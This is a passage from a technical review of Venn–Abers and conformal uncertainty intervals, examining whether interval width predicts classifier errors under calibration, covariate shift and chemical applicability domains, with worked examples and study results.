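At a threshold of 0.5, the merged probabilities misclassify the two cases with the widest intervals and correctly classify the other two. But across all four cases, the wider the interval, the closer the probability is to 0.5, so the examples can't show that width adds information about error beyond closeness to 0.5. Johansson and colleagues interpret a probability near 0.5 as uncertainty about the label and a wide interval as uncertainty about the probability.

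Their experiments produced enough errors to test whether interval width tracks error. The precision and recall they report for the calibrated random forest imply about 45 false alarms and 119 missed failures per round. They could have sorted these 164 errors by interval width and compared the number in each band with the number expected.

A test of whether wider intervals go with more errors would have to account for how rare failures are. About 17% of the random forest's predicted failures were false alarms, while only 1.2% of its "no failure" predictions were wrong. Each round had only about 264 predicted failures, compared with over 9,700 other predictions. The top of the score range therefore had few calibration cases, which probably made the intervals there wider. If so, wide intervals would go with errors over the whole data set simply because failures are rare. A fair test would compare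 wide and narrow intervals among predicted failures only.

Decision trees would make the test particularly easy, because every case in the same leaf gets the same score and so the same interval. Johansson and colleagues draw a tree in which each leaf's width shows the width of its interval and the strength of its colour shows the probability. Adding the number of wrong labels in each leaf to this drawing would show whether the wide leaves had more errors than their probabilities predict. But with so few distinct scores, a leaf may be wide mainly because it has few calibration cases.

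### Lane changes

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* reports average interval widths for two models that predict whether a driver will change lanes within the next four seconds. The data come from drone recordings of about 45,000 km of highway driving. One model describes typical driving behaviour with Gaussian mixtures, which are combinations of bell curves, and the other uses gradient boosting. Both update their probabilities with each new frame.

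| Model | Balanced accuracy | Calibration error | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 89.4% | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| Gradient boosting | 95.2% | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct labels averaged over the classes. The Gaussian mixture's error rate on this measure is more than twice that of gradient boosting, but its intervals are only about 6% wider on average. Anyone who tried to choose the more accurate model by its average width would have had almost nothing to go on. (The accuracy covers three classes, left, right and no change, while the widths are for the simpler question of whether any change happens, so the comparison is rough.)

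The average widths may be similar because width mainly reflects the number of calibration cases in a block. A width of about 0.03 corresponds to roughly 30 cases per block, and both models could have blocks of that size even though one separates the classes better. Comparing the two averages does not show whether, within either model, frames with wide intervals are misclassified more often.

For both models, the calibration error, which measures how far the merged probabilities typically were from the observed rates, is slightly larger than the average interval width. Consecutive frames of a recording are also strongly related, so 30 frames may contain much less information than 30 independent cases, and the width is not adjusted for this.

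### Claims without a test

Angelopoulos and colleagues and Löfström and colleagues state that wide intervals signal uncertainty, but neither group supports this with a count of errors by width. The 2012 experiments by Vovk and Petej don't include one either. Van der Laan and Alaa make the more specific claim that the spread of Venn–Abers predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, because it narrows quickly as the calibration set grows, but they also give no count of errors by width.

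The hospital could easily test this claim by calibrating the same classifier on two separate sets of patients and measuring how much each new patient's merged probability differs between the two calibrations. Width would probably predict this difference well, because probabilities based on few cases vary more between samples.

A good result would support what van der Laan and Alaa say. It would not show whether the hospital should expect more errors where intervals are wide, because a probability can rise from 0.05 to 0.20 without changing the label.

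The rejection tests for Calibrated Explanations, described in the previous section, counted errors, and one of the rejection rules used interval width. But the developers compared that rule with and without difficulty estimates, so the results measure what difficulty estimates add to a rule that already includes width. Measuring what width adds would have required comparing the rule with and without width at the same rejection rate.

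These studies cover molecules, doses, explanations, machines and drivers, but none examines classifiers built on language models, such as automated graders or moderation filters. Those classifiers could behave differently, because the relationship between width and error depends heavily on how a classifier distributes its scores.

### Good merged probabilities are not evidence about width

Venn–Abers has a good record as a calibration method, and it is tempting to count this in favour of the intervals. The largest recent comparison is *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, which covers 21 classifiers on the binary tasks of TabArena, a collection of data sets in table form. The researchers held out one fifth of each data set at a time for testing and took a separate calibration set from the remaining data. They then compared the calibrated probabilities with those of the uncalibrated classifiers:

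| Calibration method | Average change in log loss | Share of cases where log loss improved | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.17% | 63.2% | −4.14% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.91% |
| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% | – |

Beta calibration is a parametric method like Platt scaling, but with a more flexible curve. It outputs a single probability without an interval, yet it reduced log loss more often than Venn–Abers did and by nearly as much, so intervals are not necessary for good probabilities.

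The results also show that probabilities can improve a lot while the labels hardly change. With the threshold kept at 0.5, no method increased accuracy by more than 0.008% on average. Log loss can fall sharply without any label changing, for instance when a method changes a wrong prediction of 0.999 to 0.95. Venn–Abers does this well because merging pulls wide intervals towards 0.5. Width therefore contributes to a better log loss, but we can't tell from this whether cases with wide intervals have more errors than their merged probabilities imply.

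No score calculated from merged probabilities can show whether interval width tracks classifier error. If we replaced every interval in the benchmark with another that merges to the same probability, however narrow, the log loss, Brier score, calibration error and accuracy would stay the same. The good results that Mervin and colleagues and Johansson and colleagues report for merged probabilities therefore don't show whether width tracks error either.

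Venn–Abers increased the computing time for predictions by 139.5% on average, while beta calibration left it almost unchanged. Since the two methods had nearly the same log loss, a hospital might reasonably want evidence that the interval width is useful before accepting the extra computing time.

The benchmark would be a good source of that evidence, because the researchers have published their code and results. Someone could rerun the experiments, save p0 and p1 for each test case before merging them, and count the wrong labels by width among cases with similar merged probabilities. Because the benchmark includes 21 classifiers with very different score distributions, this would also show whether any relationship between width and error holds in general or only for some kinds of classifier.

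## Unfamiliar inputs and shifted data

In the inductive version, the interval's width depends on a case only through its classifier score, so a wide interval may not flag an unfamiliar case, such as a patient unlike anyone in the calibration set. The classifier may give that patient an ordinary, confident score. The validity guarantee offers little protection because it assumes exchangeability, which is least plausible for the cases that differ most from the calibration data.

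### How a narrow interval goes wrong

Exchangeability can fail even if every new patient looks familiar. In the earlier group, half the patients have a 5% risk, half have a 55% risk, and everyone gets the interval from 0.300 to 0.301. Suppose they all have a score of 0.4, and the hospital starts taking referrals from a clinic where nine in ten patients with that score are high-risk. Half of the referred patients with a score of 0.4 are sick (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 55% = 50%), but their interval is still 0.300 to 0.301.

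The mix of patients behind the score has changed, but no patient's risk has. This is called covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses an artificial example to show that calibrating the same classifier on the original data and on the new data can give different results. Under this shift, the proof of the Venn–Abers guarantee fails at its first step, which treats each patient on the list as equally likely to be the new one.

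The relation between inputs and labels can change too. If a new blood analyser reads 20% higher than the old one, some healthy patients get measurements that used to indicate disease. Each patient's measurements resemble earlier ones, so comparing them with the calibration set doesn't reveal the problem.

With an unfamiliar input, the failure can go like this:

1. A random forest learns from patients with antibody levels up to 100. None of its trees splits on a level above 60.
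2. A patient arrives with a level of 900. In every tree, she lands in the same leaf as a patient at 95 whose other measurements are the same, so the forest gives both a score of 0.97.
3. The block at 0.97 has 500 calibration patients, of whom 490 are sick.
4. If she joins this block under both labels, her interval runs from 490/501 to 491/501, or 0.978 to 0.980.

No step uses the fact that nobody in the training or calibration data had a level near 900. Logistic regression could give her a score even closer to 1 than it gives the patient at 95. Friesacher, Engkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, cite earlier work showing that neural networks are also often overconfident and that their calibration deteriorates as the shift in the data grows.

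This limits the claim by van der Laan and Alaa that the range of Venn–Abers predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. The range reflects uncertainty about the curve from scores to probabilities, which is small with 500 patients in a block. Uncertainty about whether the curve applies to a patient with a level of 900 is also epistemic, since data on such patients would resolve it, but the width of the range doesn't include it.

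### Venn–Abers on later compounds

Chemists call the region where they expect a model to be reliable its applicability domain. In *Explicit applicability domain calculations*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson examine Venn–Abers probabilities for compounds newer than the training data and ask whether a separate familiarity check can identify the compounds with unreliable probabilities.

The classifiers were random forests, calibrated with the cross version using five folds. Each compound's input is a 1,024-bit fingerprint that encodes its substructures. A tree can only split on bits that vary in its training data, so a new substructure has no effect on the score unless it shares a bit with a familiar one. A compound with novel chemistry can therefore get a confident score.

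Most of the data came from two public collections. The first has twelve toxicity tests from Tox21, with 5,361 to 6,690 compounds each. The second has twelve targets from the ChEMBL database, with 758 to 2,714 compounds each. In both, the researchers used 80% of the compounds for training and calibration, and tested on two later-dated sets per target. They also used about 5,000 compounds from the agrochemical company Syngenta, labeled by whether their half-life in soil is below 100 days. At each of four time points, they trained on all earlier compounds and tested on the 110 to 215 new ones.

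Their familiarity check uses only chemical structure and needs no labels for the new compounds:

1. For each training compound, find the three most similar other training compounds and average the distances to them. The distance between two compounds is 1 minus the number of fingerprint bits they share, divided by the number that at least one of them has.
2. Take the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the training set.
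3. Calculate the same average for the new compound, from its three nearest training compounds.
4. Place the new compound outside the domain if a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would produce such a large distance at most 5% of the time.

The cut-off is about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. For example, if the mean were 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.12, compounds with an average distance above about 0.60 would be outside.

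Hosni and colleagues then compared the test compounds inside and outside the domain on nine measures. Four of these, such as balanced accuracy, describe how well the classifier separates the classes. The other five describe how well the merged probabilities match the outcomes. One is a Brier score that gives both classes equal weight, and the other four come from a calibration plot. For each test compound, this plot compares the merged probability with the share of positives among all test compounds whose probability is within 0.05 of it.

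To test significance, they shuffled the "inside" and "outside" labels up to 1,000 times and checked how often chance alone produced an equally large difference. They then corrected for the number of tests. Each percentage below is a share of targets or time points, with a range because the results depend on the measure and the test set:

| Data | Measures of | Worse outside | Significantly worse outside | Significantly better outside |
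|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | Class separation | 67–83% | 17–50% | 0–8% |
| ChEMBL | Probabilities | 25–92% | 0–50% | 0–8% |
| Tox21 | Class separation | 25–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tox21 | Probabilities | 67–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soil persistence | Class separation | 0–75% | 0% | 0% |
| Soil persistence | Probabilities | 75–100% | 0% | 0% |

Probabilities were usually less reliable outside the domain, but the difference was significant only for ChEMBL. The Tox21 test sets had 4 to 20 compounds outside the domain, 2–4% of the total, so even a large effect could have been missed. In the later ChEMBL sets, 57–96% of compounds were outside.

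The ChEMBL results also depend heavily on the measure. On the earlier of the two test sets, the Brier score was worse outside the domain for 11 of the 12 targets. On the later one, the typical gap between stated and observed rates, which is the most direct measure of miscalibration, was larger outside for only three. Small samples may partly explain this second result, because where few compounds are inside the domain, the observed rates there are noisy, which makes the gap look larger.

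In the study, 6.8% of significant differences were in the unexpected direction, slightly more than the 5.5% that the correction should allow. Hosni and colleagues attributed the unexpected ones to chance.

Across both public collections, balanced accuracy was better than chance in 76% of results inside the domain and 46% outside. The R² of the calibration plot was above zero in 74% of results inside and 39% outside. A negative R² means the classifier's probabilities fit the observed rates in the plot worse than giving every compound the average observed rate would have.

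For one ChEMBL target, CHEMBL206, this R² falls from 0.90 on a random test set to 0.17 on the later-dated one, although the typical gap between stated and observed rates is 0.12 on both. R² compares that gap with the spread of the observed rates, so these numbers imply that the spread fell from about 0.38 to about 0.13. R² therefore fell mostly because the classifier was worse at sorting the later compounds into groups with very different rates of activity, not because its calibration got worse.

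The theorem behind Venn–Abers intervals doesn't guarantee that they contain the true class probability. Hosni and colleagues think this is guaranteed if a higher score means a higher chance of the positive class, but the theorem requires exchangeability, not this ordering. A shift can raise the rate of positives at every score without changing the order of the scores, and every interval would then be too low.

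All the classification measures in the study use the merged probability, so the results show where Venn–Abers estimates become unreliable but don't test whether wider intervals indicate this unreliability. Hosni and colleagues leave a cut-off on p1 − p0 for future work. They mention that the difference correlates loosely with structural similarity, citing Mervin and colleagues, who found large gaps at intermediate similarity to known active molecules. A familiarity check should instead give the widest intervals to the most unfamiliar molecules.

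The code and public data sets are available, so someone could compare interval widths inside and outside the domain for compounds with similar merged probabilities. If the widths are about equal, a hospital or a chemist can't use them to recognise unfamiliar cases.

### Interval size in the regression experiments

The regression half of the study does measure interval size, though for a different method. Hosni and colleagues used aggregated conformal prediction, which takes the median lower and upper limits of 20 conformal intervals, each from a different random split of the data. They aimed for intervals that contain the true value 68% of the time. Each interval's length is proportional to e^σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual trees' predictions for that compound. If the trees' predictions vary more for an unfamiliar compound, its interval is longer, even if their average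 is ordinary.

They used 21 ChEMBL targets and split each data set in two ways. The random split spread similar compounds across five folds. The cluster split kept similar compounds together, so the test compounds differed more from the training data. For the enzyme COX-2, one fold of each kind gave these results:

| | Random fold | Cluster fold |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (RMSE) | 0.74 | 0.93 |
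| Average interval size | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| Coverage | 69% | 61% |
| Rank correlation of interval size and error | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Errors grew by 26% but intervals widened by only 10%, so coverage fell. Interval width was a modest guide to error on familiar compounds and a slightly weaker guide on less familiar ones.

Across all 21 targets, coverage in the cluster folds was lower outside the domain than inside about 75% of the time. Average coverage inside the domain was below 68% for every target, though several came close. Interval size correlated positively with error in 93% of results inside the domain and 75% outside it. After correction for multiple tests, the only uncertainty measure that differed significantly between the two was interval length, which was greater outside the domain for 20% of targets.

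The results were clearer in a second Syngenta data set, with about 22,000 measurements of how readily compounds dissolve in fat rather than water. Intervals were significantly longer outside the domain at all four time points. Average coverage inside the domain exceeded 68% at two time points and came very close at a third, but coverage outside the domain never reached 68%. Interval size outside the domain correlated positively with error at only two of the four time points. Longer intervals marked the unfamiliar compounds as a group, but they were still too short and were a poor guide to which of those compounds had the largest errors.

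### Can an interval define its own domain?

Some researchers think a good uncertainty estimate makes it unnecessary to check separately whether an input resembles the training data. Arvidsson McShane, Norinder and colleagues (2024) argue in *CPSign* that most such checks are ad hoc and lack a proven theoretical basis. To address this, they present conformal prediction, which gives wider intervals to compounds less similar to the training data. But they acknowledge that its guarantee can be hard to achieve when laboratory tests drift over time or when the test compounds have different core structures from the training compounds.

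In *Beyond Heuristics*, Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026) added conformal intervals to existing toxicity and chemistry models from the VEGA platform. VEGA also gives each prediction a domain index from 0 to 1, which combines similarity to the training data with other checks. Across 52 regression models, the rank correlation between this index and interval width ranged from about −0.7 to +0.06, with a median of −0.327, so less familiar compounds tended to get wider intervals. At low index values, 90% intervals contained the true value 88.8% of the time, but this figure combines training and test compounds, and a model's errors are usually smaller on compounds from its own training set.

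They also applied the method to about 500,000 chemicals without using measured values. The average interval covered 47% of the training range at very low index values and 26% at high ones. Intervals were again wider for less familiar chemicals, but without measured values nobody can tell whether the wider intervals were wide enough.

These intervals respond to unfamiliar compounds because a second model predicts the size of the error from the compound's fingerprint. Jeliazkova and colleagues point out that this model relies on the same idea of structural similarity as a domain check. Inductive Venn–Abers intervals use no comparable model, so their results don't carry over to them. In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), the intervals are wider on data sets unlike the training data, but a neural network itself produces the lower and upper probabilities, so the same caution applies.

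Following an earlier proposal by Hanser and others, Hosni and colleagues first ask whether the model applies to a compound, and only later whether the prediction is certain enough to act on. An interval is calibrated on past cases, so it may be unreliable for a new case that differs too much from them, and relying on its width to reveal this is circular. Hosni and colleagues add that larger errors outside the model's domain would be harmless if the stated uncertainty rose to match, but dangerous if it did not.

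The circularity argument seems decisive for inductive Venn–Abers intervals, which depend only on the score. It is weaker for intervals that use distance from the training data, although the Syngenta results show that even these may widen too little.

A familiarity check can miss unreliable predictions. For the weedkiller trifluralin, one VEGA model had a perfect domain index of 1, indicating a familiar compound. But the 90% interval for its dose prediction spanned more than 70% of the training range, which made the prediction nearly useless. A domain check that compares only inputs would also miss the blood analyser that reads 20% higher.

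Jeliazkova and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary, but also suggest replacing the many existing domain measures with interval width. *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* likewise treats uncertainty estimates as an addition to domain checks. Many researchers use neither. Of 155 studies on heart ion channels covered by *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*, 29 reported a domain check and 6 reported an explicit method for quantifying uncertainty.

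### Reweighting and recalibration

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a hospital can correct for it by reweighting the calibration patients. Each patient gets the weight r(x), which is how common her measurements x are in the new population relative to the old one. In the referral example, low-risk patients fall from 50% to 10% of those with a score of 0.4, so each gets a weight of 0.2. High-risk patients rise from 50% to 90%, so each gets a weight of 1.8. The weighted rate of disease is (0.2 × 5% + 1.8 × 55%) / 2 = 50%, which is correct for the new population.

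Angelopoulos and colleagues describe these weights for conformal prediction. In a Venn predictor with a fixed category, they would also change the width. The new patient counts with her own weight r, and if the calibration patients in her category have a total weight of R, then

p1 − p0 = r / (R + r).

When every weight is 1, the width is 1 / (n + 1). If the new patient's measurements are 50 times as common in the new population as in the old one, and R is 500, the width is 50/550, or 0.09, instead of 0.002. The proof still works, with each patient's chance of being the new one proportional to her weight. With the right weights, width would respond to unfamiliar inputs.

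The right weights are hard to find. A hospital has to estimate r(x) from data, and it has the least data on the patients for whom r(x) is largest. Gupta and colleagues prove that reweighting gives approximate calibration if the weights are known, and that with suitable estimates of the weights, calibration still holds in the limit of large samples. If the weights are unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved, they call the problem "hopeless". *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) adds that reweighting can't repair a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so it would not help with the new analyser.

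*Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations* (2022) presents a Venn-type classifier that avoids estimating r(x). The classifier returns a label only if the label's lower probability is high enough. Because it calibrates each category separately, it stays calibrated when the proportions of the categories change. In the referral example, this would work if low-risk and high-risk patients had separate categories.

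To be more cautious, the user can count the new case more than once. Suppose 97 of 99 calibration cases in a category have the predicted label. The lower probability is 97/100, or 0.97, if the new case counts once, and 97/109, or 0.89, if it counts ten times. With the tenfold count, a classifier that requires a lower probability of at least 0.95 would return no label. The interval also widens, but the user's choice of count sets the amount, which is the same for every case in the category.

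Another remedy is to recalibrate on newer data. Hosni and colleagues cite conformal prediction studies that replaced random calibration sets with more recently tested compounds. In some data sets, this restored coverage partly or fully, even though the new calibration compounds still differed from the test compounds. Hosni and colleagues suggest trying a similar approach with Venn–Abers, using clusters of related compounds as calibration sets.

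However, recent labelled cases are usually scarce. If a hospital replaces 1,000 old calibration patients with 50 new ones, the n^(−2/3) heuristic predicts intervals about seven times as wide. The extra width reflects the smaller calibration set, not how unusual a patient is.

In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) studied data from 15 of a drug company's laboratory tests, with 5,082 to 92,161 compounds each. They split each data set by date into five parts, trained on the earliest one, two or three, calibrated on the next and tested on the one after that. The methods they compared included Venn–Abers, Platt scaling and averages over several neural networks. They found that pronounced shifts impair popular methods of estimating uncertainty, so calibrating on newer data is not a complete remedy.

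When no correction is available, Hosni and colleagues suggest either using predictions only inside the domain or assuming maximum uncertainty outside it. For a Venn–Abers predictor, maximum uncertainty would mean replacing the calculated interval with one from 0 to 1. This would have applied to between 57% and 96% of the compounds in the later ChEMBL test sets.

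## Evidence from other intervals and prediction sets

Few studies examine how classifier error varies with the width of Venn–Abers intervals, but related work covers conformal prediction sets, regression intervals and intervals from model ensembles. Those findings apply only partly to Venn–Abers intervals, because the different outputs widen for different reasons. For instance, class overlap enlarges a conformal set but leaves a Venn–Abers interval narrow if the block has many calibration cases.

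### Set size and human disagreement

If large conformal sets mark ambiguous images, people should disagree more about how to label those images. Hagos and Lundström (2025) tested this in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, using images that several people had labelled. They trained eight neural networks on each of four data sets, built conformal sets with three methods, and compared the size of each image's set with the number of different labels people had given the image.

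The simplest of the three methods, LAC, includes every label whose probability reaches a cut-off. APS starts with the most probable label and adds others until the total probability reaches a cut-off, and RAPS does the same with a penalty for long lists. The last column below gives the range over all 24 combinations of network and method. A rank correlation is 1 if both measures rank the images in the same order and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

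| Data set | Content | People per image | Images with two or more labels | Rank correlation with set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Small photographs, 10 classes | About 50 | 56.2% | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| MLRSNet | Satellite images, 46 classes | 50 | 97.2% | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| FER+ | Facial expressions, 7 classes | About 9 | 69.8% | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5 | 15.8% | 0.32 to 0.36 |

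Counting the different labels people chose gives the same result whether one person in fifty disagrees or the group splits evenly between two labels. Hagos and Lundström therefore repeated the comparison on the two data sets that record individual votes, using the entropy of the votes, which is higher when people split more evenly. The highest correlation rose only from 0.26 to 0.27 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.46 on FER+.

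Some of this weakness comes from the set-up. On CIFAR-10H, the average LAC set contained 1.04 labels, so nearly all images had the same set size, which left little variation to correlate. LAC also returns an empty set when no label reaches the cut-off, which tends to happen for very uncertain images, and the correlations exclude these sets. On MLRSNet, a picture of an airport can have the labels "airport" and "airplane" because both are correct, so a network's high confidence in "airport" is not a failure to detect ambiguity.

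Set size followed the network's own probabilities much more closely than it followed human disagreement. The rank correlation between set size and the entropy of those probabilities was above 0.5 in most combinations and reached 0.95, so the sets add little information beyond the probabilities. The networks were well calibrated, with a median calibration error of 0.024, but their uncertainty still did not resemble human disagreement.

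Average set size rose with the error rate across the networks that Hagos and Lundström compared. On MLRSNet, LAC sets averaged 1.03 labels for the most accurate network (94.6%) and 2.11 for the least accurate (84.4%). By contrast, the two lane-change models had almost equal average Venn–Abers widths, although one made more than twice as many errors as the other.

With two classes, set size adds no information beyond the probability. If LAC's cut-off is 0.3, the set contains both labels for every patient with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and one label for everyone else, so its size is only a coarse measure of how close the probability is to 0.5. Venn–Abers width does not have this fixed relation to the probability, so the weak correlations between set size and human disagreement don't refute width as a warning. They do make it less plausible that width would reveal ambiguity, since even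 set size, which class overlap directly increases, followed human disagreement only loosely.

### Set size as a reason to reject a case

Two images can have sets of the same size although one is much harder than the other. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, trace this to the p-values behind the sets. A label's conformal p-value is

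(1 + number of calibration cases that fit at least as badly) / (1 + n),

where n is the number of calibration cases, and "fit" refers to how well a case's label agrees with the model's prediction. A 95% set includes every label with a p-value above 0.05. Three labels with p-values of 1, 0.06 and 0.06 therefore give the same set as three labels with 1, 0.9 and 0.8, although the first case has a clear favourite.

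Chau and colleagues propose the second-largest p-value as a measure of uncertainty, because it expresses how plausible the runner-up is. (They also propose a second measure that uses all the p-values.) To compare it with set size, they let image classifiers reject the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. The table gives this accuracy in per cent, averaged over all rejection rates. They tried set size at five error levels, from 1% to 30%:

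| Ranking by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech101 | FMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest p-value | 97.34 | 88.16 | 98.53 | 97.54 |
| Set size, best error level | 97.37 | 86.81 | 98.43 | 97.29 |
| Set size, worst error level | 93.73 | 81.53 | 97.95 | 92.69 |

Set size was nearly as good as the p-value on three of the four data sets at its best error level, but up to 6.6 points lower at its worst. The best level was 5% on CIFAR-100 and 1% on CIFAR-10 and FMNIST. In a separate experiment on choosing which cases to label next, small levels sometimes did worse. Choosing a 90% set because that coverage sounds reasonable may therefore give a poor warning of classifier errors.

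Chau and colleagues present their measures as epistemic uncertainty, but rejection tests don't isolate it, because they count wrong labels and class overlap also causes those. Their main comparison also omits an obvious baseline, the classifier's own highest probability. With two classes and LAC's score, the p-value of the less likely class rises as that class's probability approaches 0.5, so ranking patients by this p-value would be practically the same as ranking them by the classifier's highest probability.

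### Why single errors follow interval length only loosely

In regression, the error is the distance between the predicted and the actual number. *Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification* (Guha, Natarajan and colleagues, 2024) divides the range of outcomes into 50 bins and trains a neural network to give each bin a probability. The conformal set keeps the outcomes whose probability is above a threshold, chosen to give 90% coverage. On artificial data whose noise grows with the input, the intervals are longer where the noise is larger.

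On several other data sets, Guha and colleagues plotted each prediction's absolute error against the length of its interval and found that the two were "not strongly correlated". Even ideal intervals would produce a weak correlation, so this result is only weak evidence against using length as a warning.

An interval describes the spread of errors a case could have, and the observed error is one random draw from that spread. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for half the cases and 2 for the other half. Ideal intervals would be twice as long for the second half. But a case from the second half would have a smaller error than a case from the first about 30% of the time, and the rank correlation between interval length and absolute error would be only 0.35. Hosni and colleagues found similar rank correlations, 0.37 and 0.30, for the enzyme COX-2.

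For wrong labels the ceiling can be even lower, because each label is either right or wrong. Let e be a patient's true probability of getting a wrong label, and ē the average of e over all patients. If a warning signal gave e exactly, its correlation with actual errors would be

SD(e) / √(ē(1 − ē)),

where SD(e) is the standard deviation of e across patients. If half the patients have an error probability of 5% and the other half 25%, the correlation is 0.10 / 0.36, or 0.28. Yet a hospital would find this signal very useful, since five-sixths of the errors are in the second group.

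Averaging over cases removes the noise of single draws. In the regression example, the average absolute error would be twice as large for cases with long intervals as for the others. Guha and colleagues describe only the case-by-case relation, so their result is consistent with both good and useless interval lengths. For the same reason, a low correlation between Venn–Abers width and wrong labels would not settle whether width tracks error, and error rates by width band are more informative.

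The random-draw argument is a less convincing explanation for the results on human disagreement. CIFAR-10H has about fifty votes per image, so chance affects its measure of ambiguity much less than it affects a single error.

Standard conformal regression gives every case an interval of the same length, as with the dose intervals for Parkinson's patients, so length can't correlate with error. Other versions scale the length by an estimate of each case's difficulty or start from estimated quantiles of the outcome. Chau and colleagues point out that the differences in length then come from the underlying model, not the conformal step. They show that in these common methods the conformal step gives every case the same profile of p-values, so it can't separate cases by epistemic uncertainty.

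The calibration step in inductive Venn–Abers is different because block sizes vary, and the intervals vary with them. But both steps have a similar limit, since neither can detect anything about an input that is missing from the model's output.

### Moving an interval and widening it

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that someone considers possible. With two classes, it reduces to an interval for the probability of the label 1. As an example, Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, take n coin tosses with k heads and use the interval

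k / (n + s) to (k + s) / (n + s),

where s sets how cautious the interval is. They choose s = 2. With s = 1, this is exactly the Venn interval for a fixed category with n calibration cases. Their analysis of how to turn an interval into a single measure of uncertainty therefore applies to Venn–Abers intervals too, although their experiment uses a different kind.

An interval can become more uncertain in two ways. It can move towards 0.5 without changing its width, as from 0.10–0.20 to 0.40–0.50, or it can widen around the same midpoint, as from 0.10–0.20 to 0.05–0.25. Width responds only to widening. A measure of total uncertainty has to respond to both, and for an interval from a to b, Hüllermeier and colleagues propose

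total uncertainty = min(1 − a, b).

They split this into two parts:

min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a).

The width b − a is the epistemic part. The other part, min(a, 1 − b), is the least aleatoric uncertainty that any probability in the interval would involve. For the interval from 0 to 1 it is 0, which doesn't mean that the outcome is certain once the probability is known, only that it could be. Applied to the four intervals from the section on what makes an interval wide, the measures are:

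| Interval | Width | Least aleatoric uncertainty | Total uncertainty | Expected error rate after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4995 to 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.020 to 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 17% |

Total uncertainty ranks the two intervals near 0.5 above the two far from it, while width ranks the interval from 0 to 0.20 above the one for the coin toss.

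The last two columns are similar for a reason. Merging under log loss divides p1 and 1 − p0 by 1 + w, where w is the width. The smaller result is the expected error rate at a threshold of 0.5, so

total uncertainty = (1 + w) × expected error rate.

For a Venn–Abers interval of width 0.02, the two differ by 2%. Ranking a hospital's patients by total uncertainty would therefore give almost the same order as ranking them by the merged probability, except where intervals are very wide.

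Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that only their formula meets six conditions. One is that widening an interval must have the same effect wherever the interval lies. Another is that moving an interval and widening it must count equally. This second condition is a choice about what uncertainty should mean, not a finding about errors, and it makes complete ignorance (the interval from 0 to 1) twice as uncertain as a coin known to be fair. They concede that this makes less sense for prediction, because a fair coin is already about as hard to predict as anything can be.

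The common alternative, the highest entropy of any probability in the interval, has the opposite problem. It reaches its maximum whenever the interval contains 0.5, so it gives the same score to 0.49 to 0.51 as to 0 to 1. This may matter little for predicting wrong labels, but the score doesn't show which of the two cases more data could help with.

Hüllermeier and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures by letting a classifier reject its most uncertain cases. They used nine well-known data sets, built the intervals from random forests of 100 trees, and averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test data. Accuracy on the remaining cases rose clearly with six of the measures, including plain interval width. The two exceptions both subtract one kind of uncertainty from another.

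This is better evidence for width than most of the Venn–Abers studies provide, because it counts wrong labels. But the intervals come from a whole forest, so two patients with the same average score can have different widths, which can't happen in an inductive Venn–Abers predictor. The trees also probably disagree most where the classes meet, which would make the intervals widest near 0.5. The measure min(a, 1 − b), which leaves out the epistemic part, also did well, so the experiment doesn't separate what width contributes from what the probability already provides.

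Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues (2023) combine position and width in the same way to find hidden objects in aerial images. In *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, they count a pixel as high-confidence if its whole 80% credible interval [a, b] lies below 0.2 or above 0.8, which is the same as requiring min(1 − a, b) to be below 0.2. A narrow interval around 0.5 fails the rule, and so does one from 0.05 to 0.40.

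The share of pixels that pass the rule depends heavily on the method used to compute the intervals. On one simulated scene, Ries and colleagues found that 81% of pixels passed with a Bayesian neural network fitted by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. Only 27% passed when they fitted the network with variational inference, a faster approximation, and 71% passed with a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks. At least some of these intervals must have misrepresented how much the data supported each prediction.

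### Short intervals are not necessarily informative

Researchers often judge interval methods by coverage and average length, preferring shorter intervals among methods with the right coverage. Guha and colleagues, for example, report the shortest intervals on 10 of 16 data sets. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method can do well on both criteria by making some of its intervals worthless.

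In one example, two doctors estimate recovery times. In the past, 60% of patients recovered within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years", which is right for 60%. Bob picks three quarters of his patients at random and tells them "0 to 5 years", and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. He is also right for 75% × 80% = 60% of patients, but his average interval is 3.75 years long instead of 4.

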